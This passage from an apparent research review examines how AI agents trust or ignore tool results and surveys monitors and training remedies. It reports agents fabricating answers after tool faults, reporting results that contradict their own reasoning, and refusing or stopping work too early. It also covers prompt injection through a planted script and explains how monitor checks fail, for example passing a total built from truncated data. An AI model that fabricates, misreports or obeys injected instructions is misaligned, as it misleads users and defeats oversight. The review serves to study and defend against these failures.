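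In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) ran the same data-analysis tasks with correct and falsified tool results. In one task, the agent had to find the store with the highest revenue, and the tool returned the right amount with the wrong store's name. The source table was unchanged, so the agent could have looked up the answer. Across 118 tasks, a GPT model in three harnesses succeeded in 92% to 99% of runs with correct results and 59% to 67% of runs with falsified ones. This gap understates the effect of a false result, because the agent received one in only 74% to 86% of the runs meant to include one.

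An agent whose tools have always worked has reason to believe a normal-looking result. But these tables had at most 12 rows, so checking a result took little effort. The main tests also falsified only one result per run, so another tool call would have returned correct data. When Tao and Yin falsified later results as well, some agents checked and still adopted the wrong answer.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which agents often repeated falsified search results, summaries and calculations, should be interpreted with the same care. When a model could answer a question correctly without a tool, it still replaced the right answer with the tool's false one in 56.4% of cases for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for calculations. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave up right answers in 33% to 40% of cases. These rates may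 not show excessive trust, because an agent that is 90% sure of a sum should normally accept the answer of a program that is almost never wrong.

Some of the agents' other responses in the same study are harder to defend. Agents repeated an unrelated search result, such as "11" in answer to a question about the chancellor, in 12.6% of cases. They also repeated 24.5% of calculations that were wrong by a factor of between two and about a hundred, half of which also had the wrong sign.

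Stated reliability also had little effect on whether agents repeated false results. Yang and colleagues labelled false search results with a reliability score and told six models to take it into account. The models repeated the false content in 73.7% of cases when the score was 0.95 and in 71.5% when it was 0.10. In the order example, the same change in r would lower the belief that the order is cancelled from 68% to 1%. The two-point difference is very small, even though the models may have had reason to discount the labels and several search results with the same false value could seem to confirm one another.

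Some models reported results that contradicted their reasoning. When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search results or calculations included a warning to the user. An agent that is 84% sure should tell the user that it has some doubt.

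### EnvTrustBench

Agents also did badly on EnvTrustBench, a benchmark in which they meet stale, wrong or malicious claims while they work. The benchmark, introduced in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026), has 11 kinds of task, including choosing a backup to restore, replacing a password and approving a database change. Each case has a correct decision, a wrong decision that a misleading claim supports, and records that would let the agent find out which is right. In the backup task, a note claims that the current snapshot is incomplete and recommends an older one, but the official registry still lists the current one as safe.

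The researchers wrote five cases for each kind of task and ran each case five times with 14 combinations of model and harness. Agents made the wrong decision in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the lowest failure rate, at 55.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw had the highest, at 96.4%. GPT-5.5 in Codex failed in 88.7% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI in 85.8%. The harness can make a large difference. Qwen3.6-Plus's failure rate ranged from 67.3% to 89.5% across five harnesses.

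Sheng and colleagues describe these as stress tests, not estimates of how often deployed agents fail. They used feedback from earlier runs to write later cases, which may have made those cases harder. They also report no results for the same tasks without the misleading claim. They expect agents to succeed on those tasks, but without the results we can't tell how much of the 83.3% the claim caused.

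Some of the benchmark's verdicts are also debatable. In one case, the agent runs a diagnostic script, which reports that the current build setting has failed and recommends another. The configuration files support the current setting, and the benchmark counts following the script as an error. But a fresh test result is often better evidence than a configuration file, and an agent would usually be wrong to ignore it. The agent's clearer mistake is acting without resolving the conflict.

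*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) ran a simpler test of stale information, using notes stored in small models' memory. The models relied on an outdated note in 92% to 100% of cases when it was the only one they had. When the notes gave both the stale and current values, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters still used the stale value half the time, while those with 4 and 8 billion almost never did. However, a stale note that looked recent harmed the larger models most.

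### Too much distrust

Agents can also give up on a tool too soon. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) made the first tool call fail with a temporary error, such as a timeout, and gave full credit if the model then retried correctly. Accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points on average across 21 models. One small model failed to recover in 808 cases, and in 47% of them it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later.

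*AgentRobustBench* shows that models rely on the wrong cues when they choose a tool. Misleading names and descriptions lowered accuracy by about 40 points, and models often picked a tool whose name suggested that it was cheap or fast even though its description listed a higher cost. The paper does not test whether models trust plausible false data, because none of its 22 alterations produces any.

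Needless checking is another form of distrust. In 32 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, no available check was worth its price, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 needless checks by all models, 61 could not have improved the next decision, whatever the result. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a check that saved only 0.046 on average. Some models also skipped useful checks, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 cases.

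### Instructions inside a result

A web page or document that a tool returns may contain instructions for the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection when someone has planted the text to take control of the agent. The agent can be right to believe that the tool reproduced the page accurately, but whoever wrote the page still has no authority over the agent. The agent should treat the instruction as a fact about the page and keep to its user's task.

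Tao and Yin change only the data and never add a command. The line between data and commands is less clear in EnvTrustBench, because some of its misleading claims recommend an action. In one case, a downloaded script contained text describing it as the current handover for a database change, and running it would have recorded the change as approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the script, worked out what it would do, and checked the approval records instead of running it. It made the right decision in all five runs. The agent gained evidence by reading the script without obeying it, which it would have missed by refusing to read the script at all.

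### Why a test needs correct and faulty results

Training an agent always to believe its tools would stop it from overriding correct results, but it would then accept every false one. Training it to be suspicious would have the opposite effect. EnvTrustBench tests agents only with false results, so an agent that believes nothing would get full marks. A test with only correct results would likewise give full marks to an agent that believes everything.

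Several studies tested agents with both correct and false tool results. Tao and Yin ran each task under both conditions, and Yang and colleagues measured accuracy with correct results as well as how often agents adopted false ones. The *MemToC* experiments also used both, so they could show that small models usually follow a tool whether it is right or wrong. Cheng and colleagues studied cases where a model's memory and its tool disagreed, and counted how often the model wrongly chose either one, though they did not control what the tool returned.

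SafeActBench, by Lin and colleagues, adds a safeguard against blanket refusal. Besides the cases that call for an action, it has 175 in which the agent should investigate and then do nothing. An agent that refuses at once fails these cases. Depending on the model and harness, agents stopped before finishing the required investigation in 22% to 63% of runs.

Testing both kinds of result also makes it possible to work out whether a remedy is worthwhile. Let f be the share of results that are false, and suppose that every error costs the same. If a remedy prevents an error on a share x of the false results but causes a new error on a share y of the correct ones, it helps only when

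f × x > (1 − f) × y.

Yang and colleagues prompted six models to compare search results with what they already knew. This lowered adoption of false results by 7.8 percentage points (from 75.4% to 67.6%), but also lowered accuracy with correct results by 3.3 points (from 94.2% to 90.9%). If each false result a model no longer adopts counts as one error prevented, the prompt helps only when more than about 30% of results are false. A prompt to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of false results by 5.4 points and left accuracy with correct results at 94.2%, so it would help however few results are false, if the extra calls are ignored.

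## Do more reasoning, better instructions or training make agents heed their tools?

More reasoning, better instructions and different training have each helped agents heed their tools in some experiments but failed or backfired in others. The findings on reasoning seem to conflict most, mainly because the researchers measured different failures.

### Taking the written reasoning away

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar and colleagues reran their broken-tool experiments with agents that wrote actions but no reasoning. Accuracy barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, which implies that honest failures fell from 37.1% to 28.9%. Written reasoning did not help these agents find the right answer, but it made them less likely to assert a wrong one when they failed.

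When agents did not reason in writing, fabrication rose for all four models and after every kind of fault. It went from 38% to 52% of runs after partial results, and from 16% to 28% after malformed output. Kaynar and colleagues explain that writing out its reasoning gives an agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before building on it. That is plausible, but reasoning gave limited protection, since agents that reasoned still fabricated in 38% of runs with partial results.

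### Reasoning for longer

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* varied the amount of reasoning instead of removing it. Engländer and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort in environments that contained a planted solution. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent used the solution, counting only runs in which it had discovered the solution.

| Reasoning effort | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
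|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.7% | 2% | 0% |
| Medium | 36.7% | 6% | 0% |
| High | 45.7% | 18% | 0.5% |

More reasoning clearly helped on the first two benchmarks. On AppWorld it made almost no difference, although the agent saw the description of the solution command in at least 97% of runs at every setting. At low effort, the agent completed only 4.2% of the AppWorld tasks even with the solution available, so it had good reason to use the command.

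The instructions may explain part of this contrast. The Terminal-Bench prompt told the agent to examine every file it found, and the solution was a file. An agent that reasons for longer may follow that instruction more reliably. The AppWorld prompt told the agent to list the available commands but didn't tell it to try each one. However, the SWE-Bench prompt didn't tell the agent to examine every file either, and use of the solution still rose there, so following instructions more reliably can't be the whole explanation.

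Higher effort also raised the agent's success rate on the ordinary Terminal-Bench tasks, which had no planted solution, from 18.8% at low effort to 44.5% at high. Planting a solution raised the success rate by 12.2 percentage points at low effort, 20.4 at medium and 11.4 at high. The agent used the solution most often at high effort but gained less from it than at medium effort, probably because it could already solve more of the tasks alone.

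### Training a model to reason

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They tested how models respond when they lack the tool a request requires. In one test, the model had no tools, and the user asked for something that required one, such as the current time in a named village. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Each test had 296 requests, and a language model judged whether the response made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

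To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, one that had to write its reasoning before each action and one that acted directly. The researchers also tested two Qwen3 models that can either reason first or answer directly, with no change to the model.

| Model | Version | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
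|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before the training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Training a model to reason has a very large effect. Training on school mathematics, which involves no tools, also raised the rates, so the model had not merely learned to call a tool whenever it saw a request. Its ability to follow instructions barely changed, and its score on a standard test of tool calling rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have seen an improvement.

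Yin and colleagues attribute the jump to the reasoning step, because the two training runs used the same data, reward and settings. But the average reward on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.45 with reasoning and only to 0.28 without it. The reasoning version may have hallucinated more because it had more thoroughly learned the habit of calling tools. A fairer comparison would use versions that had reached the same reward.

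Switching reasoning on in an already trained model had much less effect than training a model to reason, which accounts for most of the alarming numbers. All four rates for the Qwen3 models went up, but only the increase from 36.2% to 56.8% is clearly larger than chance would produce with 296 requests.

### Overthinking in early reasoning models

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected that the first generation of reasoning models relied on their own predictions over feedback from the environment. They had 19 models work on real software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score each run for overthinking from 0 to 10. A high score meant that the agent planned at length without acting, issued several dependent actions without waiting for results, or gave up because it predicted failure.

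Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. But within a single model, more reasoning went with less overthinking. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.43 at high reasoning effort and 2.77 at low effort. Cuadron and colleagues describe the low-effort score as 35% higher, but by their own figures it is about 14% higher, and scores varied far more than that between individual runs.

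The interface mattered more than the effort setting. With native function calling, o1's overthinking score at high effort fell from 2.43 to 1.05, and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The text-based format, which lets a model write one action after another before any result arrives, therefore probably caused some of what the judge scored as overthinking.

### Four different measurements

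These studies do not measure the same thing, so their results can all be true.

| Study | What varied | What the agent could get wrong | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Written reasoning, present or absent | Asserting a wrong answer after a tool fault | Fewer fabrications |
| Engländer and colleagues | Effort setting of one model | Leaving a discovered solution unused | More use on two benchmarks, almost none on the third |
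| Yin and colleagues | Training, or a switch in a finished model | Calling a tool that is missing or unsuitable | More hallucinated tool use |
| Cuadron and colleagues | Type of model, or effort setting of one model | Acting on predictions instead of feedback | Worse across models, slightly better within o1 |

The tests by Yin and colleagues have one step and no real tool result, so a model cannot neglect, misread or override one. A model fails by requesting a tool that doesn't exist (a fault in the action) or by also writing that tool's output (an invented observation). A model could become more likely to call tools and also more careful with what they return.

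The direct evidence suggests that agents heed a tool's result more when they are allowed to reason after receiving it. That evidence comes from two studies and a handful of models, and neither study shows that reasoning makes an agent notice a flaw that the result does not reveal. *The Reasoning Trap* is better evidence about how developers train reasoning models, because a reward for completing tasks can teach a model to call a tool even when it should say that it has no suitable one.

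### Telling an agent to be honest

Kaynar and colleagues also added a short clause to the prompt telling agents to say when data was unavailable and never to make up a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, though the benefit depended on the type of fault. The share of correct answers fell only slightly, from 45.6% to 44.9%.

| Fault | Fabricated, ordinary prompt | Fabricated, honesty prompt |
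|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial result | 38% | 40% |

The prompt more than halved fabrication after a denied permission and did nothing after a partial result, which is the most harmful fault. The reason is that the instruction has a condition. It tells the agent what to do when data is unavailable, so the agent must first recognise that some data is unavailable. Let N mean that the agent notices the fault. Then

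P(fabricate) = P(N) × P(fabricate | N) + P(not N) × P(fabricate | not N).

An honesty instruction can lower P(fabricate | N), the chance that an agent makes up a value when it knows that something is missing. A message such as "permission denied" makes N almost certain, so lowering that chance has a large effect. When a tool silently returns half the rows of a table, N is unlikely, and most fabrications come from the second term, which covers cases where the agent doesn't know that anything is missing. The agent that added up those rows and reported the total revenue wasn't trying to make anything up, so the instruction would give it no reason to change its answer.

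An instruction can get around this if it does not depend on the agent suspecting a fault. For example, a prompt could tell the agent to compare the number of rows with a separate count after every query, so that it would find the gap routinely. This requires extra calls, and someone has to know in advance which check would reveal the fault.

An explicit instruction can have little effect even when the model can easily tell that it applies. Yin and colleagues told their reasoning-trained model, "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." The prompt listed no tools, so any call would have broken this rule, but the hallucination rate fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. The user's request named the missing tool and asked the model to use it, so the two instructions conflicted, and training had rewarded the model for making calls.

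### Telling an agent to look around

Engländer and colleagues tested five prompts on Terminal-Bench, all with gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort. The middle column gives the share of all runs in which the agent used the planted solution, and the last column gives the success rate on the ordinary tasks.

| Prompt | Used the solution | Solved ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 23.1% | 40.0% |
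| Explore the environment first | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Explore, and be curious | 30.1% | 42.4% |
| Explore, and reflect on each result | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Explore, and examine every file | 37.1% | 44.5% |

The most specific instruction worked best, and it also gave the best results on tasks with no planted solution. But telling an agent to examine every file is close to telling it to open the solution. The increase shows that agents can sometimes follow such an order, but it is weak evidence that they became better at noticing things.

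General advice to be curious or to reflect added about one point to the effect of exploring. But the published text of the reflection prompt also includes the order to examine every file. If the agents received that text, asking them to reflect after each command lowered their use of the solution from 37.1% to 30.6%.

Timing seems to matter more. In another test, the harness waited until the solution first appeared in the agent's input, then inserted a question about whether anything the agent had observed could be relevant to the task. Use of the solution rose from 37.1% to 53.3%, and the success rate from 55.9% to 60.0%. The question didn't mention the solution, but its timing was a hint. An ordinary harness can't identify which result needs more attention. It could insert the question after every result, but the reflection prompt did roughly that and helped little.

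### Estimate, verify, update

Wang, Leong and colleagues, who used probes to study what agents believed before and after an observation, designed a prompt called Estimate-Verify-Update that turns reflection into a fixed procedure. After each result, the agent writes what it expected, compares that with the observation, and writes a revised description of its situation, called the belief state. The next turn starts from that description instead of the full record of earlier observations.

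The turn below shows the procedure for an agent that needs a knife.

| Step | Text (constructed) |
|---|---|
| Old belief state | "I am in the kitchen and holding nothing. I have not found a knife." |
| Action | Go to the coffee table |
| Observation | "On the coffee table, you see a knife and a vase." |
| Estimate | "I expected the coffee table to have no knife on it." |
| Verify | "There is a knife on it, which contradicts what I expected." |
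| Update | "I am at the coffee table and holding nothing. There is a knife on this table." |
| Next action | Take the knife from the coffee table |

Without the procedure, the agent could go straight from the observation to a thought such as "I still need to find a knife". The comparison makes that harder, because the agent has just written that the knife is there.

Wang, Leong and colleagues tested the procedure in two household simulators, ALFWorld and VirtualHome, and in ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments. They added it to prompted agents and trained small models to follow it. The table gives success rates without and with the procedure, on tasks unlike those used in training.

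| Model and method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to write thoughts (ReAct) | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to act without thoughts | 42.3% → 47.6% | 7.2% → 12.8% | 46.0% → 52.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained by imitation | 20.1% → 33.6% | 8.0% → 25.6% | 11.2% → 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by imitation | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
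| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The gains for DeepSeek with ReAct are small: about three of the 134 such tasks in the ALFWorld test and about one of the 125 in the VirtualHome test. DeepSeek gained more when it had previously written no thoughts, but its score then only matched that of ordinary ReAct on ALFWorld and VirtualHome, and was lower on ScienceWorld. For this model, most of the benefit may come from writing any reasoning at all.

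The small trained models often gained far more. A weak model has more room to improve, and it may not compare results with expectations unless forced to. The models trained by imitation also learned from examples that included the extra text, so they had more to imitate than the baseline models.

### What the comparisons isolate

The procedure's name suggests that the agent predicts a result before seeing it, and Wang, Leong and colleagues describe it that way. Their formulas differ from this description. Let B_t be the belief state after step t, E_t the estimate and V_t the comparison. With a_t as the action and o_t as the observation it brings back, the agent writes

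E_t ~ π(· | B_{t−1}, a_t, o_t),

V_t ~ π(· | B_{t−1}, a_t, o_t, E_t),

B_t ~ π(· | B_{t−1}, a_t, o_t, E_t, V_t),

where π is the model. The observation o_t is already in the first line. The actual prompt works the same way. After the result has arrived, it asks, "What did you expect to see? What did you actually see?" The estimate is therefore the agent's account of an earlier expectation, and the agent can adjust that account to fit what it has just read.

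One of the study's measurements fits this reading. The researchers applied their probes after each stage of the procedure and found that the estimate alone had already moved the agent's belief towards the truth. If the estimate had merely stated the old, wrong expectation, it should have left the belief unchanged or pushed it further from the truth.

The procedure also did better than four alternatives, which had the agent restate the observation, write a belief state directly, reflect on its progress, or predict the result of a possible next action. None of these removed only the estimate, so the comparisons don't show whether stating an expectation is necessary.

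They also tested whether extra text alone could explain the gain by prompting DeepSeek to reflect several times. With this prompt, DeepSeek completed 46.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 47.6% with ordinary ReAct and 49.8% with Estimate-Verify-Update. It also wrote slightly more reasoning than with Estimate-Verify-Update (153 tokens against 138). This suggests that length doesn't explain the gain, although the difference between 46.3% and 49.8% is about five tasks.

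A bigger complication is that Estimate-Verify-Update also shortens the agent's input. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, Qwen2.5-3B trained by reinforcement learning scored 52.8% without the procedure and 70.8% with it. MEM1, a control that summarises the history but makes no explicit comparison with expectations, scored 64.9%. If MEM1 used the same model, summarising the history accounts for about 12 of the 18 points gained, and the comparison for at most the other 6.

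With Qwen2.5-3B, the procedure cut the average number of tokens per task from 1,213 to 893, because the agent read a shorter input and needed fewer turns. But an agent that leaves a fact out of its belief state may not see that fact again.

A cleaner test would have the harness collect the estimate before running the tool, so that the agent could not adjust it afterwards. Asking for an estimate could also backfire, because the probes showed that a wrong belief formed before the observation arrived, and writing that belief down would repeat it in the agent's input.

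### Why training leaves out the observations

Developers often train agents on records of successful runs, but the training treats the observations in them differently from the thoughts and actions. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, give the usual form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. With g as the goal and h_{i−1} as the history before step i, the loss for one run is

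L = − Σ_i log π(r_i, a_i | g, h_{i−1}).

The loss sums over the thoughts r_i and actions a_i but not the observations o_i. The model still receives each observation as part of the history before its next step. Engineers call this masking the observation tokens. Engländer and colleagues likewise trained only on the agent's own messages.

Without the mask, the loss would also include

− Σ_i log π(o_i | g, h_{i−1}, r_i, a_i),

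and training would teach the model to predict what each tool returns. That is the same distribution from which a model draws an invented observation when nothing stops it after an action. The harness supplies the real result, so the model has no need for this skill. Much of the content is also unpredictable, such as the status of a new order, so the model would learn to write whichever value is most common.

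Masking tool output has a further purpose in reinforcement learning, which makes the model's choices more or less likely depending on how the run ended. The model did not generate the words of a database response, so adjusting their probability would credit or blame it for text that another program wrote.

A model trained with masking can still invent tool output. Its earlier training data usually included many logs and command-line sessions, so it can already imitate what tools return. Masking only avoids strengthening that ability.

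Training on expert examples also doesn't teach the model to use what it reads. A tool result affects the loss only if it helps predict the next thought or action. If the expert searches for an order, finds it and carries on as planned, the model could predict most of the expert's next step from the plan alone. Training then does little to make the model depend on the result. This fits Engländer and colleagues' explanation of why agents ignore planted solutions.

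They tried three training methods without success, so the remedy is not obvious. They removed and restored files in the middle of a run, selected training runs whose first steps showed curiosity, and inserted misleading turns from which the agent had to recover. They masked the misleading turns so that the model would learn the recovery and not the mistake.

### Rewarding the right thing

Gao and colleagues had more success with the narrower goal of making models better at using unfamiliar tools. They had a stronger model generate example runs in which it first tried out the tools, then solved the task and corrected itself when a call failed. They trained a smaller model to imitate these runs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

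They tested the imitation stage with and without the self-correction, using Qwen2.5-7B on the StableToolBench benchmark. Leaving the corrections out of the training runs lowered the success rate from 59.7% to 56.2%, and leaving out the initial trials lowered it to 55.4%. Examples of an agent reacting to an error seem to help, but these figures measure completed tasks, not how often the model ignored a result.

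The reward in the second stage was

R = R_format + R_correct.

During training, the model got one point for following the required format and one for a correct final answer, whether or not it used what its tools returned. A model that looks up a capital city, ignores the result and answers correctly from memory can still get both points. In tasks that no model can answer from memory, a correct answer is better evidence that the model used the result, so the choice of training tasks matters as much as the reward.

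Other methods, such as StepTool, reward individual tool calls. When *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested StepTool, the share of hallucinated calls barely changed, going from 50.8% to 52.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Calls counted as hallucinated if they used an unsuitable tool, were badly formed, contained a made-up argument or were repeated needlessly.

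Relign, a method from 2024, trains a model to defer instead of making a hallucinated tool call, either by switching to other tools or by asking the user for missing information. The model first learns from examples with unsuitable tools or missing details. It then trains on pairs of responses in which a correct call ranks above a deferral and a deferral ranks above a hallucinated call. This second stage uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of hallucinated calls fell from 50.8% to 14.6%.

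GPT-4o both labelled the preference pairs and judged the final test, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4o prefers. The finding also concerns faulty calls much more than ignored results. Repeating a call that has already returned the same output is the only error category that relates to ignored results, because the agent should have learned from the first one. Xu and colleagues found that this error improved less than the others.

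Yin and colleagues also used DPO to repair their reasoning-trained model. This lowered the hallucination rate without tools from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the reward on tasks with suitable tools fell from 0.45 to 0.34. They conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. Relign is evidence against this conclusion, since it raised Llama's ordinary success rate from 82.6% to 87.7%. However, almost two thirds of the tasks in that benchmark were impossible by design, which favours a model that stops when it can't complete a task.

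A trainer could reward the use of evidence directly by giving the model the same task twice with different tool results and rewarding it only if its answers differ in the right way. An agent that says "Friday" whether the lookup returns "shipped" or "cancelled" would lose the reward in at least one of the two runs. The trainer would also have to include some false results, as a fair test does.

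## What checks outside the model catch a departure from tool results?

A developer who can't retrain a model can still compare what it writes with what its tools returned. The harness can make this comparison after each step, before an action that changes something, or when the agent submits its answer. These checks catch many false claims, but they can also reject correct answers. They are weakest when the tool's output is incomplete.

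### The Monitor, check by check

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar and colleagues added a Monitor to the agents in their broken-tool experiments. Once an error appears in a run, a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the record after every step and can add an instruction to the agent's next turn, at most five times per run. When the agent submits a final answer, the Monitor also applies four checks, three of them in ordinary code.

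| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Grounding (code) | Whether any of the main values in the answer appears in a tool's output |
| Surface (code) | Whether the answer states a value that code can check |
| Recomputation (code) | Whether a sum, average or count matches the same calculation on the rows the agent retrieved |
| Drift (language model) | Whether the answer addresses the question in the task |

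If the answer states no checkable value, the agent must restate its result. If the answer fails another check, the agent receives an explanation and may revise once, so it can still give a correct answer after a mistaken veto. The recomputation runs before the grounding check can veto an answer, because an agent that adds up a column correctly may report a total that no tool returned.

An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 blocked correct answers and 46 blocked wrong ones. Kaynar and colleagues explain that the model was judging whether answers were correct, which it had no way to verify.

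The newer version did much better.

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Monitor without the drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

Kaynar and colleagues call the version in the last row "code-only", but they describe only the drift check as switched off. The step-by-step supervision, which uses a language model, apparently still ran, so the comparison doesn't show how much the three code checks achieve by themselves.

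The supervision may explain much of the rise in correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was stronger than any of the agents, and its prompt listed each kind of fault in the experiment and a suitable response. The weakest agents also gained the most. Correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 55% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek-V4. A deployed agent may gain less, because it will meet faults that nobody has listed in advance.

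Fabrication fell for all four agents, but Claude Haiku 4.5's share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points. Some of the Monitor's vetoes were wrong because the recomputation misread tasks that asked for a derived value, such as a total converted into another currency. The grounding check can miss invented values because it vetoes an answer only if none of the main values appears in a tool's output. An answer with one number from a tool and several invented ones would pass.

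The Monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. Nearly all of the Monitor's calls were for supervision, since the final checks need at most one.

### Why the 32,000 total passes

The agent that received half the rows of a table and reported $32,000 as the total for all of them would pass every final check:

1. The answer states a number, so it passes the surface check.
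2. The recomputation adds up the rows the agent retrieved and also gets 32,000.
3. The grounding check has no reason to veto a total that the recomputation has confirmed.
4. The task asked for total revenue and the answer gives a total revenue, so there is no drift. The prompt for this check also tells the model that the numbers are already verified and that it should not judge them.

Let R be the full set of rows, R′ the rows the tool returned, and v(x) the revenue in row x. The recomputation tests whether

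answer = Σ_{x ∈ R′} v(x),

but the user needs the sum over R. The agent also summed over R′, so the check repeats its mistake.

The Monitor did little against partial results. It lowered the fabrication rate after them only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the drift check the rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than with no Monitor. A truncated result raises no error to trigger the supervision, and the Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. A program that compares the answer only with the log can't detect rows that never reached the log. Detecting them requires new information, such as a separate count of the rows.

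### Gathering evidence before an action

ACCORD, the system by Jiang and colleagues, collects new information before the agent does something that may be hard to undo. When the main agent proposes an action that would change its environment, such as placing an order, the harness pauses and passes the proposal to a second agent, along with the task and the history. The second agent then works in three stages:

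1. It searches the history for relevant facts that the main agent may have overlooked.
2. It makes read-only calls to find facts that are missing. The harness blocks any call that would change something.
3. It approves or rejects the action.

An approved action goes ahead. After a rejection, the harness deletes the attempt from the history, adds the evidence the second agent found, and has the main agent propose again. The second agent may pass on only evidence, not its opinion, so that the main agent corrects itself using evidence from the environment.

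In AppWorld, the second agent also checks the final answer before the main agent submits it. In a worked example from the second agent's prompt, the main agent is about to report that a user has 23 playlists. The second agent goes through the music library page by page until it reaches an empty page, and counts the playlists. This would expose an answer based on only the first page, which the Monitor's recomputation would miss. It would not help if the tool returned the same damaged data again, as in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments.

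The check also has two gaps by design. The second agent approves an action if it can't determine whether the action is correct, and the harness carries out the action anyway after a set number of rejections.

Before each action in ALFWorld, the second agent describes the current state of the household instead of giving a verdict. It bases the description on what the main agent has observed and what it can check itself. The main agent then chooses its action again.

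| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed without ACCORD | With ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, standard | GPT-5-mini | 63.7% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld, standard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 92.3% |
| AppWorld, standard | Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| AppWorld, harder | GPT-5-mini | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| AppWorld, harder | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| AppWorld, harder | Qwen3.5-27B | 63.1% | 69.8% |
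| ALFWorld | GPT-5-mini | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-27B | 80.7% | 88.1% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0% | 40.4% |

Some of these gains come from instructions that ACCORD adds to the main agent's prompt, telling it to explore the environment first and to inspect content instead of guessing. With GPT-5-mini, these instructions alone raised completion to 72.0% on the standard AppWorld tasks and 60.4% on the harder ones. The second agent therefore contributed 6.0 of the 14.3 points gained on the standard tasks. On the harder ones, it contributed only 2.2 of the 20.6 points, or about nine of 417 tasks.

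GPT-5-mini completed fewer tasks when it checked its own actions without new evidence. Jiang and colleagues tested Self-Refine, in which the agent criticises and revises its proposed action before carrying it out. Completion fell from 63.7% to 60.1% on the standard AppWorld tasks and from 70.6% to 62.4% on ALFWorld. With Self-Refine, the agent often made wrong assumptions about the environment and then used them to reject its own actions. The early version of the Monitor had a similar weakness, since it also relied on a model's opinion of an answer that the model could not verify.

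GPT-5-mini gathered more evidence with ACCORD by making more read calls. On the standard AppWorld tasks, it had made an average of 40.2 by its tenth action that changed something, compared with 24.3 without ACCORD. Each check also requires further calls to the model, and Jiang and colleagues list the higher token use as a limitation.

### Catching errors or withholding answers

A monitor can reduce the number of wrong answers by withholding answers, even if it can't tell which are wrong. Gurram tested for this effect with a rule-based monitor that makes no model calls. It withholds the answer after a second failed or invalid tool call, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result.

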